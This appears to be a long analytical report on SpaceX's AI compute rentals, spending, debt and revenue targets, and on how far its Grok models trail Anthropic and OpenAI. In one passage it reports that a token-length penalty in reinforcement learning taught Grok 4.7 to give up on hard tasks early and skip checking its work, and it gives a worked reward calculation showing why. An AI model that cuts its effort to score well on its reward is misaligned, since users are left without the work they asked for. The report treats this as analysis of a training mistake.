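| $12.3 million | Industry benchmark in the draft | $5.6 billion | 4.5 |
| $25 million | SpaceX's spending in 2025 | $11.6 billion | 9 |
| $44 million | SpaceX's spending in 2026 | $20.2 billion | 16 |

The last two rows are rough estimates. Some of the spending went on power equipment and buildings for chips that SpaceX hadn't installed yet, which makes the cost look too high. Leased equipment might not appear in capital expenditure, which would make the cost look too low. Anthropic's chips included the older ones at Colossus, which were probably cheaper. A reasonable estimate of the payback time is therefore nine to 16 months, not one month.

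A payback period of nine to 16 months would still be very good for equipment that may last five years. At $44 million per megawatt, each GPU costs about $62,000, including its share of everything else. That is roughly $1,040 a month over five years, or about $1,730 over three. Anthropic agreed to pay $3,850 a month per GPU. Even after electricity, staff and repairs, SpaceX should make a healthy profit on each chip while it is rented. But under the June terms, Anthropic could have left after about six months, before SpaceX had recovered its money on any realistic estimate.

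Johnsen said in August that new spending on compute was paying for itself in less than a year. Google's price makes that believable. If the chips Google rents draw between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts each, they would have cost between $6.8 billion and $9.8 billion, and Google's full fee would cover that in seven to 11 months. This estimate leaves out running costs, and Johnsen didn't say whether his figure included them.

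### Spending and debt

SpaceX plans to spend far more before it knows how long its customers will stay. On its October results call, it forecast capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026). That is about twice the $19.6 billion it spent in the third quarter. In August, Johnsen had told analysts to expect spending in both quarters to be close to the second quarter's $18.4 billion.

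The plan would bring SpaceX's total capital expenditure for 2026 to between $83 billion and $88 billion. Before the August results, analysts had expected $48.7 billion, according to Fortune. SpaceX also raised its year-end target for installed compute from more than 2 gigawatts to between 2.5 and 3. It had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, so it would have to add at least as much in three months as it added in the previous six.

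In November SpaceX announced another $74 billion for data centres in Arizona and Texas. How much computing power that buys depends on whether the sum includes chips. If it does, it would pay for about 1.7 gigawatts at this year's cost of $44 million per megawatt, doubling what SpaceX had in September. If it covers only construction, it would pay for about 6 gigawatts of buildings at the industry benchmark cost, and SpaceX would still need chips to fill them.

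SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from its share sale, after expenses, and then borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds. It used part of the bond money to repay a $20 billion short-term loan. At the end of June it had $100 billion in cash and securities that it could easily sell. If no other cash came in, that would cover less than nine months of capital expenditure at the rate planned for the fourth quarter.

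The bonds carry an average interest rate of 5.855%, so the interest comes to nearly $1.5 billion a year, or about $370 million a quarter. Operating income is calculated before interest expense. If SpaceX charged all the interest to the Super Intelligence segment, which it doesn't, most of the segment's $431 million profit would disappear. The bonds run for an average of 11.7 years, so SpaceX will still owe much of the money when the chips it is buying today are obsolete.

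Tunguz found the bonds trading below face value after the August results, by about 2% for those due in 2031 and 10% for those due in 2056. Bond prices also fall when interest rates rise, and long bonds fall more, so the discounts don't prove that lenders have lost confidence in SpaceX.

SpaceX had $50.7 billion of debt in 2025, and analysts expect it to borrow more. Their average forecasts are $197.4 billion of capital expenditure in 2028 and $350 billion of debt in 2029, according to Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whose figures Gerut cites.

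### The $100 billion target

SpaceX has responded to worries about this spending by saying that revenue will grow just as fast. Musk said in August that the company would reach its target of a $100 billion annual revenue run rate in December "if we basically did nothing". That would require about $8.3 billion of revenue in December, compared with a monthly average of $4.9 billion over the summer.

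Most of the increase is already under contract.

| Source of revenue in December 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's full fee | $3.1 billion |
| Google's contractual fee | $0.9 billion |
| Everything else, at its third-quarter average | $3.2 billion |
| Extra from owning Cursor for the whole month | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $7.4 billion |

That is a run rate of about $89 billion, or slightly less if Google was already paying a reduced fee in the summer. Starlink's growth should supply some of the missing $0.9 billion a month. More could come from $6.7 billion of six-month rentals starting in October, which SpaceX said in August it had just signed with an unnamed customer. If the customer was Anthropic, the table may already include that money, but if it was another company, the deal would bring in $1.1 billion a month, enough to close the gap on its own.

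The target therefore looks achievable if SpaceX delivers Anthropic's chips on time. SpaceX seems to expect to pass it soon, since it forecasts revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, or at least $11 billion a month. Anthropic and Google's contractual fees would make up about $12 billion of that, roughly a third, so under that forecast they wouldn't supply more than half of SpaceX's revenue early next year unless they rented a lot more. The other $21 billion or more is over twice what SpaceX earned from everyone except Customer B in the third quarter, so it probably depends on new rentals.

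The run rate may also overstate the coming year's revenue, because it multiplies December's revenue by 12 and so includes a full year of rent from customers who can leave in the spring.

In August, Musk expected SpaceX to earn $1 trillion a year by 2030, a year earlier than it had planned before the share sale. Otto told Fortune (2026) that this was possible but "remains a show-me story". *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Could Exit 2027 with Up to $1 Trillion* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that by October he was talking about a run rate of up to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. That is hard to reconcile with his guess in August that Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, would bring in $30 to $50 per watt, apparently per year. Ten gigawatts at $50 per watt would earn $500 billion, and he wasn't sure SpaceX would have 10 gigawatts by then.

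### Will the spending pay?

Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argues that the AI boom can't last unless businesses outside the technology sector pay for AI. EconoTimes, which reports his argument, notes that SpaceX hasn't disclosed how much of the segment's revenue comes from outside technology. The rentals show that Anthropic wants chips, but they don't resolve Moffett's objection, because Anthropic can keep paying only if its customers or investors keep giving it money.

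The research firm Gartner estimates that data-centre owners across the industry need $8.5 trillion through 2030 and that AI-linked revenue will come to at most $3.6 trillion, according to EconoTimes. It also expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by then. Unlike most neoclouds, SpaceX has profits from another business, Starlink, but they are small compared with its planned spending. At its third-quarter rate of profit, Connectivity, the segment that includes Starlink, would need about four years to earn what SpaceX plans to spend in the fourth quarter.

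Some shareholders had doubts too. By the time SpaceX reported its results in August, its shares had fallen by roughly half from their June peak. They dropped another 7% in after-hours trading that day, even though revenue had beaten forecasts. Patra and Kapadia found that analysts raised their forecasts for earnings and capital expenditure in response to the results.

Johnsen replied that spending on AI chips differs from SpaceX's other investments. A launch site is useful for decades and takes a long time to pay for itself, but he said compute was earning its money back so quickly that it was almost like an ordinary cost of making a product. If he is right, how long a chip lasts hardly matters, because everything after the first year is profit. SpaceX could also stop losing cash whenever it liked by buying fewer chips.

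The results so far give his claim some support. SpaceX spent $23.5 billion on AI capital in the first half of 2026. Between the first and third quarters, the segment's quarterly revenue excluding Cursor rose by $6.1 billion, or about $24.5 billion a year. At that rate, the added revenue would match the spending in about a year. But much of it came from Colossus, which SpaceX had paid for before 2026, and this calculation excludes running costs, so the real payback period was probably longer.

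Musk also expects rents to stay high because chips will stay scarce. He said in August that the supply of memory, the scarcest part, was growing about 20% a year while demand was growing 200% or more. He didn't give a source for the demand figure, but the shortage is real, and customers have kept signing at higher prices. The chips SpaceX buys this winter will be safe investments if rents stay high for another year or so. If rents halved before then, payback would take two years instead of one, and SpaceX would have far more equipment to pay for than it had in the summer.

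## How far behind their rivals are SpaceX's models?

In early December 2026, Grok 4.7, the newest Grok on general sale, was probably two and a half to five months behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and possibly more. The gap looked much smaller in August, when Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's best model on a widely watched index. Musk renamed the engineers' chat that same month, so either he chose the name before the result came out or the result didn't change his mind.

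### From first place to catching up

The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from every developer and combines the results into one score. Grok 4 led the index when xAI released it in July 2025, ranking slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, according to Scientific American.

By the following spring, Grok was competing with second-tier models. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 53 in April 2026, just above Meta's Muse Spark and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Grok 4.5 followed in July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a 61, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one point below Claude Fable 5 and two below Claude Opus 5. On 13 August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) said that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg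 had "muscled their way back into AI's elite ranks".

Three months later, Grok 4.6 scored 31 on the same index, though the model hadn't got worse. Artificial Analysis replaces its tests with harder ones as models improve, so a score means little unless the index version is given. Grok 4.3's score had already fallen for the same reason, from 53 at its launch to about 38 on the version in use in August.

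The table shows scores on the later version. Most of them come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* as it stood in late November.

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | probably 62 | |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 50 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | $3.68 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | probably 35 | probably $7.77 |
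| Grok 4.6 | SpaceX | 31 | $4.68 |

The score of 35 for Grok 4.7 is an inference. One entry at 35 points is for a model that can take in 500,000 tokens at once, the same limit as Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, while nearly all the models around it can take in a million. The score also fits because Grok 4.7 ought to score a few points more than Grok 4.6. If the entry belongs to another model, Grok 4.6 still scored less than half as many points as the leader.

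Google's latest models, the Gemini 4 family, weren't among the top four entries, which all belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Grok improved over the autumn, but its competitors improved faster. In August, Grok 4.6 was just ahead of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. By late November, Moonshot was about 11 points ahead of SpaceX with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, and Meta had passed SpaceX too. Harder tests alone can't explain the change, because every developer faced the same ones.

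### What the tests measure

The current index combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gives that model's result on each.

| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Complete long office projects | rating of 1538 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out tasks in business software | 67.0% |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts | 46.2% correct |
| CritPt (hard subset) | Solve physics problems | 40.0% |
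| HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult academic questions | 21.5% |
| FrontierCode-AA | Do engineering work on open-source software | 19.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Program and run a computer by typed commands | 17.2% |
| GDP.pdf | Reason about professional documents | 17.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific research by typed commands | 2.9% |

Low scores are normal on these tests, since a test on which every model got 90% couldn't be used to rank them. Grok 4.6 had already scored about 90% on some of the older tests. It got 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the programming test, but 17.2% on version 4.1.

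This is a reason to be careful with the August tie. When all the leading models score about 88% on a test, the differences between them are small and partly luck, even if one is much better at harder work. The gap of one or two points may have understated how far behind Grok 4.6 was. Forkast, a technology news site, noted at the time that the model matched its rivals on the combined index but trailed them on pure coding.

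### Turning the gap into months

A gap in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, and there is enough information for a rough estimate:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of a batch of models that appeared within eight days in the middle of July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Grok 4.6 matched its score on 12 August, so SpaceX was then about a month behind OpenAI.
2. Grok 4.7 is better than Grok 4.6, so it should be at least as good as GPT-5.6 Sol. By early December that model was nearly five months old.
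3. When SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra, which beat it on a test of chip design. If GPT-6 Astra was better in general, Grok 4.7 was at least two and a half months behind by early December.

The upper end of that range, five months, depends on the August tie between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the older tests missed a real difference between the two models, the gap is longer.

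The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, would be a better tool for this. It puts results from many tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared over long periods even after individual tests become too easy. Grok 4.7 doesn't seem to have a published score on it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A developer four months behind now is therefore missing about as much progress as one eight months behind in 2023.

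The gap also changes as new models are released. SpaceX was due to narrow it with Grok 4.8, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. On 10 November Musk said limited access would begin later that week for users of Grok Bot, SpaceX's system of cooperating agents. He also said the model's scores were improving but that he wasn't impressed with its current state, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

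### Where Grok does well

Grok's clearest strength in August was value for money. SpaceX charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 for output, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5 and $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $0.84 per task to test Grok 4.6. A month earlier, it had spent $1.04 per task on GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 on Claude Fable 5.

Grok 4.6 was also good at agent work. On a test of realistic office work, only Claude Opus 5 had a clearly better rating. On long projects, Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task, compared with about 103 for Claude Opus 5, and read a quarter as much text. Fewer turns usually make the work faster and cheaper.

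The price advantage had mostly disappeared by November. SpaceX still charged $2 and $6, but the harder tests required far more text, so Grok 4.6 cost $4.68 per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15 points more and cost a dollar less. If the entry at 35 points is Grok 4.7, Tencent's Hy4 matched its score for about an eighth of the cost. Grok was still much cheaper than Claude Fable 5.2.

SpaceX published some good results for Grok 4.7 at its launch, summarised in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). The model easily beat Claude Fable 5.1 on a test of legal work and on EEBench, the chip-design test. It also set records on two tests of whether a model blocks dangerous requests, one for biology and one for hacking.

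Grok 4.7's result on CursorBench is less impressive than it sounds. The model completed the programming tasks for an average of $4.69 each, less than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.1. But SpaceX ran those two at settings that favour quality over cost, so Grok was likely to be cheaper. SpaceX also owns the company that made the test.

### Users and income

Grok trails its rivals by much more in revenue than in test scores. SpaceX doesn't report revenue for Grok alone, but its 2025 revenue from Grok, X subscriptions and other AI products, excluding advertising, was less than a sixth of Anthropic's year-end revenue run rate.

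In the third quarter of 2026, Customer B, which may be Anthropic, paid SpaceX at least 3.6 times as much for computing as SpaceX earned from Grok and those other products combined.

Use of Grok appears to have grown quickly over the summer, judging by SpaceX's count of tokens. But tokens are a poor guide to the number of users, because one programmer running agents all day can use more tokens than thousands of people who each ask the chatbot a question.

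Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's model at a lower price, but only for a few weeks, which is one reason it didn't win more customers. Businesses that have built their software around Claude or GPT need time to test a replacement, and by the time they had finished testing Grok 4.6, better models were available.

Forkast suggests another way in which SpaceX's models lag. Grok 4.6 was the company's second release in a row without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what can go wrong. The omission probably matters to a bank that wants to let an agent act on its own systems, though not to someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday.

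### Did SpaceX lose the people it needed?

All of xAI's co-founders except Musk have left, and so have some of the staff who worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Losing experienced people probably does the most harm at this stage, because a large run takes months, a bad decision at the start may not show until near the end, and people learn much of how to avoid such mistakes by working on earlier runs.

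The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well, though. Most of the co-founders had gone by the spring of 2026, and Grok then gained 23 points on the index between Grok 4.3 in April and Grok 4.6 in August. SpaceX could also still do pretraining, since it credited Grok 4.7's results partly to a new base model, which is what pretraining produces. The departures may have taken time that SpaceX would otherwise have used to get ahead, but they didn't stop it from catching up for a while.

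Most of the problems SpaceX has described arose after pretraining. Grok 4.7 was due on 12 September and arrived nine days late. A mistake in reinforcement learning may have caused the delay, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers often subtract points for long answers, since every extra token costs money. SpaceX apparently subtracted too many, so the model stopped working on hard tasks early and didn't check its work properly.

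A made-up example shows how that happens. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.1 points for every thousand tokens it uses. A hard task takes 5,000 tokens, and the model gets it right 30% of the time. Trying earns 0.3 points on average, but the token penalty is 0.5, for a net score of −0.2. Giving up after 500 tokens loses only 0.05 points. Training will therefore teach the model to give up, although its users want it to try. If the penalty were 0.02 points per thousand tokens, trying would net 0.2 points and the model would learn to persist.

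### Deadlines

Musk's habit of announcing release dates puts his engineers under deadline pressure, which accounts of the AI unit describe as one of its problems. SpaceX released three models in the 11 weeks from 8 July to 21 September. That pace left little time to find a mistake like the one in Grok 4.7, and it may also be why Grok 4.6 had no model card.

But the quick releases also produced Grok's best results of the year. And SpaceX delayed Grok 4.7 when it found the problem, so Musk was willing to miss a date he had announced.

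Grok 4.8 slipped by much more. On 14 September Musk said it would finish training that week and start reinforcement learning. On 10 November he said it had only just entered reinforcement learning. One reason he gave was that SpaceX had replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used software packages for training and running models, with its own systems written in C and C++. It had also made large changes to the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers before reinforcement learning begins.

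Writing such software from scratch is a big risk for a company in a hurry. SpaceX has to find the faults in its own system, without the thousands of outside engineers who find and fix faults in JAX. The delay may be worth it if the new software makes better use of the chips, but in the meantime Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2.

### Coding

Weakness in coding is partly just another description of the gap. It may also be one of the causes, for two reasons.

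The first is money. Programmers pay far more than people who chat with a model occasionally, and they were a large part of the demand that forced Anthropic to ration Claude in the spring. A company with a weaker coding model therefore has less income to spend on its next model.

The second is that AI developers use coding models to build AI. xAI's own staff often used Claude, which suggests that they thought Grok would slow them down. Being able to buy access to Claude reduced their disadvantage. But Anthropic's staff can use new models before anyone else, and they learn from how millions of programmers use Claude Code. SpaceX had little data of that kind before it bought Cursor.

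### Could a company with idle chips be short of compute?

xAI can't have been short of chips in 2025, when it was using less than half of Colossus. It may still have been short of useful computing power, because its software got only a little over a quarter as much out of the running chips as a good competitor's did.

At that rate, the roughly 400,000 GPUs SpaceX seems to have kept for itself over the summer of 2026 would do as much work as 110,000 at a good competitor. SpaceX has probably improved its software since, so the real difference may be smaller. But buying more chips would have been an expensive way to fix a software problem, and the rewrite that delayed Grok 4.8 looks like an attempt to fix the software itself.

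By December 2026 SpaceX was short of chips, and Musk was looking for outside capacity. SpaceX had caused much of the shortage by renting hundreds of thousands of GPUs to other companies. A lack of chips may slow Grok down in 2027, but it's a poor explanation for why SpaceX fell behind, because that happened before it rented out any GPUs.

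## Has SpaceX stopped trying to build leading models?

SpaceX is still trying to build leading models. In early December 2026 it was testing Grok 4.8, preparing the much larger Grok 5, and looking for outside computing power so that it could use more of its own for training. But it has narrowed its work, closing or shrinking three AI projects between September and November while putting more into coding and Grok Bot. The size of the remaining effort depends partly on how many chips SpaceX keeps for itself, which it hasn't disclosed.

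### The projects SpaceX cut

| Project | What it was | What happened in 2026 | Where its people went |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companions | Animated characters, such as Ani, that talked with users in real time | Closed in September | Unknown |
| Digital Optimus | A joint project with Tesla to teach Grok office work | Lost some of its resources in the autumn | Tesla's engineers moved to Grok's main model and its coding ability |
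| Grok Imagine | An image and video generator | Lost nearly all its staff in early November | SpaceX laid off about 60 people |

Digital Optimus shares its name with Tesla's humanoid robot. According to IT之家, the team began by having the AI play the computer games Diablo and League of Legends on its own. Games, like office software, require an AI to read a changing screen and decide where to click. The team didn't meet Musk's expectations.

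A few employees keep Grok Imagine running and anyone can still use it, according to 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, but its future is uncertain without a proper team. The Information reports that the 60 people were laid off, so unlike the Tesla engineers, they didn't go to work on Grok's main model.

A company could close its AI companions and stop developing an image generator without giving up on leading models, since Anthropic leads without either. Losing Digital Optimus is more worrying, because office work is one of the main things businesses want from AI agents. But its engineers moved to work on the model that any such agent would depend on, and SpaceX still has Grok Bot.

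The cuts also freed some chips, but none of the published accounts shows that SpaceX rented those chips out. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes Musk as sidelining Grok Imagine while the rentals bring in money. The timing would fit a rental, since SpaceX was due to deliver the last of Anthropic's capacity in December. But SpaceX could equally have used the chips to train Grok, which was short of compute by then. Grok Imagine also needs some chips for as long as people use it.

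### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker is evidence that it still wants better models. When SpaceX revealed in April that it might buy the company, The Information argued that the main reason was that xAI couldn't catch up with the leaders in coding. Musk had said a month earlier that xAI had to be "rebuilt from the foundations up". The purchase price was nearly a quarter of the $250 billion in shares that SpaceX paid for xAI in February.

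Cursor gives SpaceX a possible source of training data that it can't get by buying chips. When Cursor suggests code, a programmer may accept it, correct it or throw it away. If SpaceX has permission to use records of those choices, each one can help teach a model which suggestions work. Corrections are especially useful because they show what the programmer wanted instead. Anthropic already had this kind of data from Claude Code.

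Buying Cursor also brings SpaceX customers. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told analysts in August that she looked forward to a "combined sales capability", according to SpaceX's transcript. Cursor's revenue in its first seven weeks under SpaceX works out to about $4.7 billion a year, and SpaceX paid roughly 13 times that. That's a high price for a company that, according to The Information, was already facing much tougher competition from Anthropic and OpenAI.

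The purchase doesn't prove that SpaceX is committed to Grok for good. Cursor has long let programmers choose between models from several developers, so it could remain a useful business even if Grok never caught up. SpaceX also paid in shares, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, so the deal didn't use cash it could have spent on data centres. But Musk told Cursor's staff that he had bought the company to catch up, and Gizmodo took the whole talk as a sign that he was determined to make Grok dominant in coding.

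### The models in training

In April Musk said that SpaceX was training seven models at once at Colossus II. Two of them had 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Musk didn't say which would become Grok 5. He had earlier described Grok 5 as a 6-trillion-parameter model, twice the size of the one underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, that would handle text, images, video and audio.

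In November 2025, Musk gave Grok 5 a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do any intellectual work a person can. He also said it would be the world's smartest AI by every measure. Its release date has since moved back by about a year.

| When Musk or SpaceX gave the date | Expected release of Grok 5 |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| 4 August 2026 | Before the end of 2026 |
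| 10 November 2026 | Perhaps January or February 2027 |

The last date comes from an exchange on X, where a user asked whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Musk said it couldn't. He called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece but thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months. Even if he is right, that may not put Grok in the lead, because Anthropic already has a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2.

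Although its model is late, SpaceX has done a lot of work that makes sense only if it plans to keep training models. It spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training and running models, and brought in engineers who had worked on Starlink and the Starship rocket. Customers such as Anthropic bring their own software, so the rewrite mainly benefits Grok.

SpaceX has also been looking for more data. It plans to train Grok 5 on everything the company has produced in nearly 25 years, which Musk expects to make Grok "by far the best engineer". Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that in September SpaceX discussed buying customer records from failed startups. Constantin points out that in Europe a defunct company can't legally sell data it never had the right to sell.

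### Data centres and satellites

SpaceX's construction plans are weaker evidence, because it can rent out whatever it builds. In October it raised its target for the end of 2027 to at least 13 gigawatts of compute. Cape Fear Advisors estimates this would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone. On a call in August, Musk said the new capacity would benefit Grok and Cursor, but that Grok's training would take a smaller share of it over time.

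The same goes for SpaceX's planned AI satellites, called Starmind. Each would carry a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a computer with 72 GPUs, and Musk expects to start launching them in 2027. They would probably suit inference better than training. SpaceX already found it difficult to spread a training run over sites around Memphis, and spreading one over hundreds of satellites would be much harder. Musk wants to use these computers on the ground too, so the design could be valuable even if the satellites are late.

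### How much compute does SpaceX keep?

SpaceX publishes its total installed compute but not the split between customers and its own models. The closest it has come to disclosing this was in August, when UBS analyst John Hodulik asked how much of the capacity arriving in 2027 SpaceX would have to reserve for training Grok. Musk said the share would fall over time and that he would expect it to be "maybe 10%".

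The other 90% would include inference for Grok's own users as well as everything SpaceX rents out, so SpaceX wouldn't be renting out the full 90%. A shrinking share can also still be a lot of compute when the total is growing fast.

| Installed compute | 10% of it |
|---|---|
| 1.4 GW (June 2026) | 0.14 GW |
| 2.5 to 3 GW (target for the end of 2026) | 0.25 to 0.3 GW |
| 10 GW (August aim for the end of 2027) | 1.0 GW |
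| 13 GW (October target for the end of 2027) | 1.3 GW |

Musk's 10% could be a large training programme or a modest one, depending on whether SpaceX meets a very ambitious construction target. A tenth of SpaceX's compute would equal all it had in March 2026 if the company reached 10 gigawatts, but would be only about the size of the original Colossus if it stayed near 3 gigawatts.

A rough calculation shows what the smaller amount could do. All the inputs except the 6 trillion parameters are assumptions.

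1. Large models often use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose that Grok 5 uses a tenth, or 600 billion, and trains on 60 trillion tokens.
2. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Six times 600 billion times 60 trillion is about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.
3. A recent Nvidia chip can do roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of them do 7.5 × 10¹⁹.
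4. The run therefore takes about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

At the 11% utilisation that xAI reportedly once managed, the run would take three months. At 2 kilowatts each, 100,000 GPUs need 0.2 gigawatts, so even a tenth of SpaceX's compute at the end of 2026 could be enough for one such run. That would still be a tight compute budget for a company trying to lead, because developers also run many experiments before the main run and a lot of reinforcement learning after it, and SpaceX has several models in training at once.

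The total that SpaceX keeps, for training and everything else, is harder to work out. The rents give a rough idea:

1. Once Anthropic pays its full fee, Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI should together pay about $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year.
2. Anthropic's June terms work out at about $33 a year per watt of compute. Google's price is about $50 per watt if its chips draw 2 kilowatts each.
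3. At those prices, $50 billion rents between 1.0 and 1.5 gigawatts.
4. If SpaceX meets its target of 2.5 to 3 gigawatts for the end of 2026, it keeps between 1 and 2 gigawatts.

The unnamed customer that SpaceX mentioned in August could take up to another 0.4 gigawatts, unless that customer was Anthropic. SpaceX may therefore keep between about a quarter and two-thirds of its compute. On 5 December Musk was urgently looking for more, which a company with 2 gigawatts to itself would hardly need to do. The lower end therefore seems more likely, or else many of the new chips aren't working yet.

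On the October results call, Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, said the rental contracts let SpaceX manage its capacity flexibly for its own training. That is true in the long run, but neither Anthropic's October agreements nor Google's contract seems to let SpaceX take chips back by giving notice before about April 2027. Musk expects Grok 5 before then, so the flexibility can't do much for that model, though it may help later ones.

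If SpaceX published how much compute it keeps for itself each quarter, outsiders could see whether Grok's share was growing more slowly than the rentals or shrinking in absolute terms. A fall over several quarters would be strong evidence that SpaceX was pulling back from building leading models. Separate figures for training and inference would be even more useful, because a company that mostly serves existing models to businesses needs a different mix from one that is trying to build the best model. None of these figures would show whether SpaceX was using its chips well, which xAI struggled to do in 2025.

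### Is SpaceX leaving the race?

The best argument that SpaceX is leaving is that it could do so gradually, without Musk ever deciding to. Each new contract brings in money at once, while each new Grok costs money and may be out of date within weeks. So SpaceX rents out a bit more every few months, first its old chips and then its new ones. Musk tells engineers to care about revenue per GPU, and training's share of the compute falls to a tenth. Eventually SpaceX is mainly a compute rental business that also runs a chatbot. The Next Web was already calling it "the rocket company that became a neocloud" in August.

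This describes the direction of the business well, and the talks with Microsoft fit it too. But SpaceX is giving up a lot of money to keep competing. It seems to have about a gigawatt of compute or more that it hasn't rented out. At Anthropic's June price, a gigawatt would bring in $33 billion a year, well over SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Some of this compute may be waiting for a customer, but Musk's search for outside compute suggests most of it is in use.

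It would also be strange for SpaceX to spend $60 billion on a company whose stated purpose is to improve Grok, and to move rocket engineers onto training software, if it were about to stop trying to build leading models. The cancelled projects don't outweigh this evidence, since none of them was the main model.

SpaceX also has a business reason to keep trying to build leading models. In Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), Cory Johnson, the chief market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, said SpaceX had capacity to rent out because Grok hadn't impressed people. He thought the rental income was good in the short run but that an excellent model of its own would be the better business over time. According to Hong, Musk expects AI to supply 99% of SpaceX's revenue in the coming years. Rent from Anthropic counts as AI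 revenue too, so that forecast doesn't necessarily mean the money will come from SpaceX's own models.

SpaceX could still gradually stop trying to build leading models. If Grok 5 is late again or disappoints, SpaceX will have a much stronger reason to rent out its chips than it did in 2026.

### Is the rent paying for another attempt?

On this account, Musk has accepted that SpaceX is behind and is using its ability to build data centres quickly to pay for model development, which the company is bad at. Anthropic's rent covers the cost of Grok until a bigger model, better software and SpaceX's own engineering data are ready. The contracts are short enough for SpaceX to reclaim the chips later. Musk's behaviour, including his promise in May never to give up, fits this account better than it fits an exit from model development.

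SpaceX's accounts show that the compute rentals have lifted the segment that includes Grok to a small operating profit. But the segment still spends far more cash than it earns, so the rent doesn't yet pay for another attempt at a leading model.

A bigger problem is that SpaceX's rentals help Anthropic improve Claude, the model that Grok has to beat. Anthropic uses the compute to serve its customers, and the income from those customers pays for the next Claude. Anthropic would have found other compute eventually, but SpaceX provided it when Anthropic needed it most.

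The plan could still be rational. If Anthropic was going to stay ahead of Grok in 2026 anyway, SpaceX lost little by renting it compute. But the plan works only if SpaceX can use the income to build a better model, and it fell behind in 2025 despite having plenty of money and idle chips.

### Coding and business customers

The staff changes suggest a narrower aim. 钛媒体 reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX's AI unit is shifting resources to coding tools and Grok Bot. The unit closed the companions and made deep cuts to the image generator, both aimed largely at the public, and moved Digital Optimus's engineers to work on coding. This fits the memo in which Mike Nicolls tied the Grok Imagine cut to business priorities, and Shotwell's comments about feedback from businesses and combined sales with Cursor.

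This explanation fits the details better than the other two. SpaceX would have no need to move engineers to coding if it were quitting model development, and it might have kept its video researchers if it only wanted the best possible model. Programmers and businesses also pay more than people who chat with animated characters.

But paying customers aren't necessarily profitable. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November, but that Musk said the cost of serving them was "unsustainably high" compared with the revenue. At a hypothetical price of $30 a month per user, Grok Bot would earn $24 million a month, the same as SpaceX would get from renting about 6,200 GPUs to Anthropic on the June terms. SpaceX would therefore earn more by renting out the chips unless it could serve about 130 users with each one. That is easy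 for a chatbot people use for a few minutes a day, but much harder for agents that work for hours.

Demand from coding and business customers doesn't fully explain SpaceX's plans, either. SpaceX wouldn't need a model that understands video and audio just to help programmers, and Musk still aims to beat Anthropic's best models. More likely, he sees coding as the way to regain the lead, since a better coding model would help SpaceX pay for and build the next Grok.

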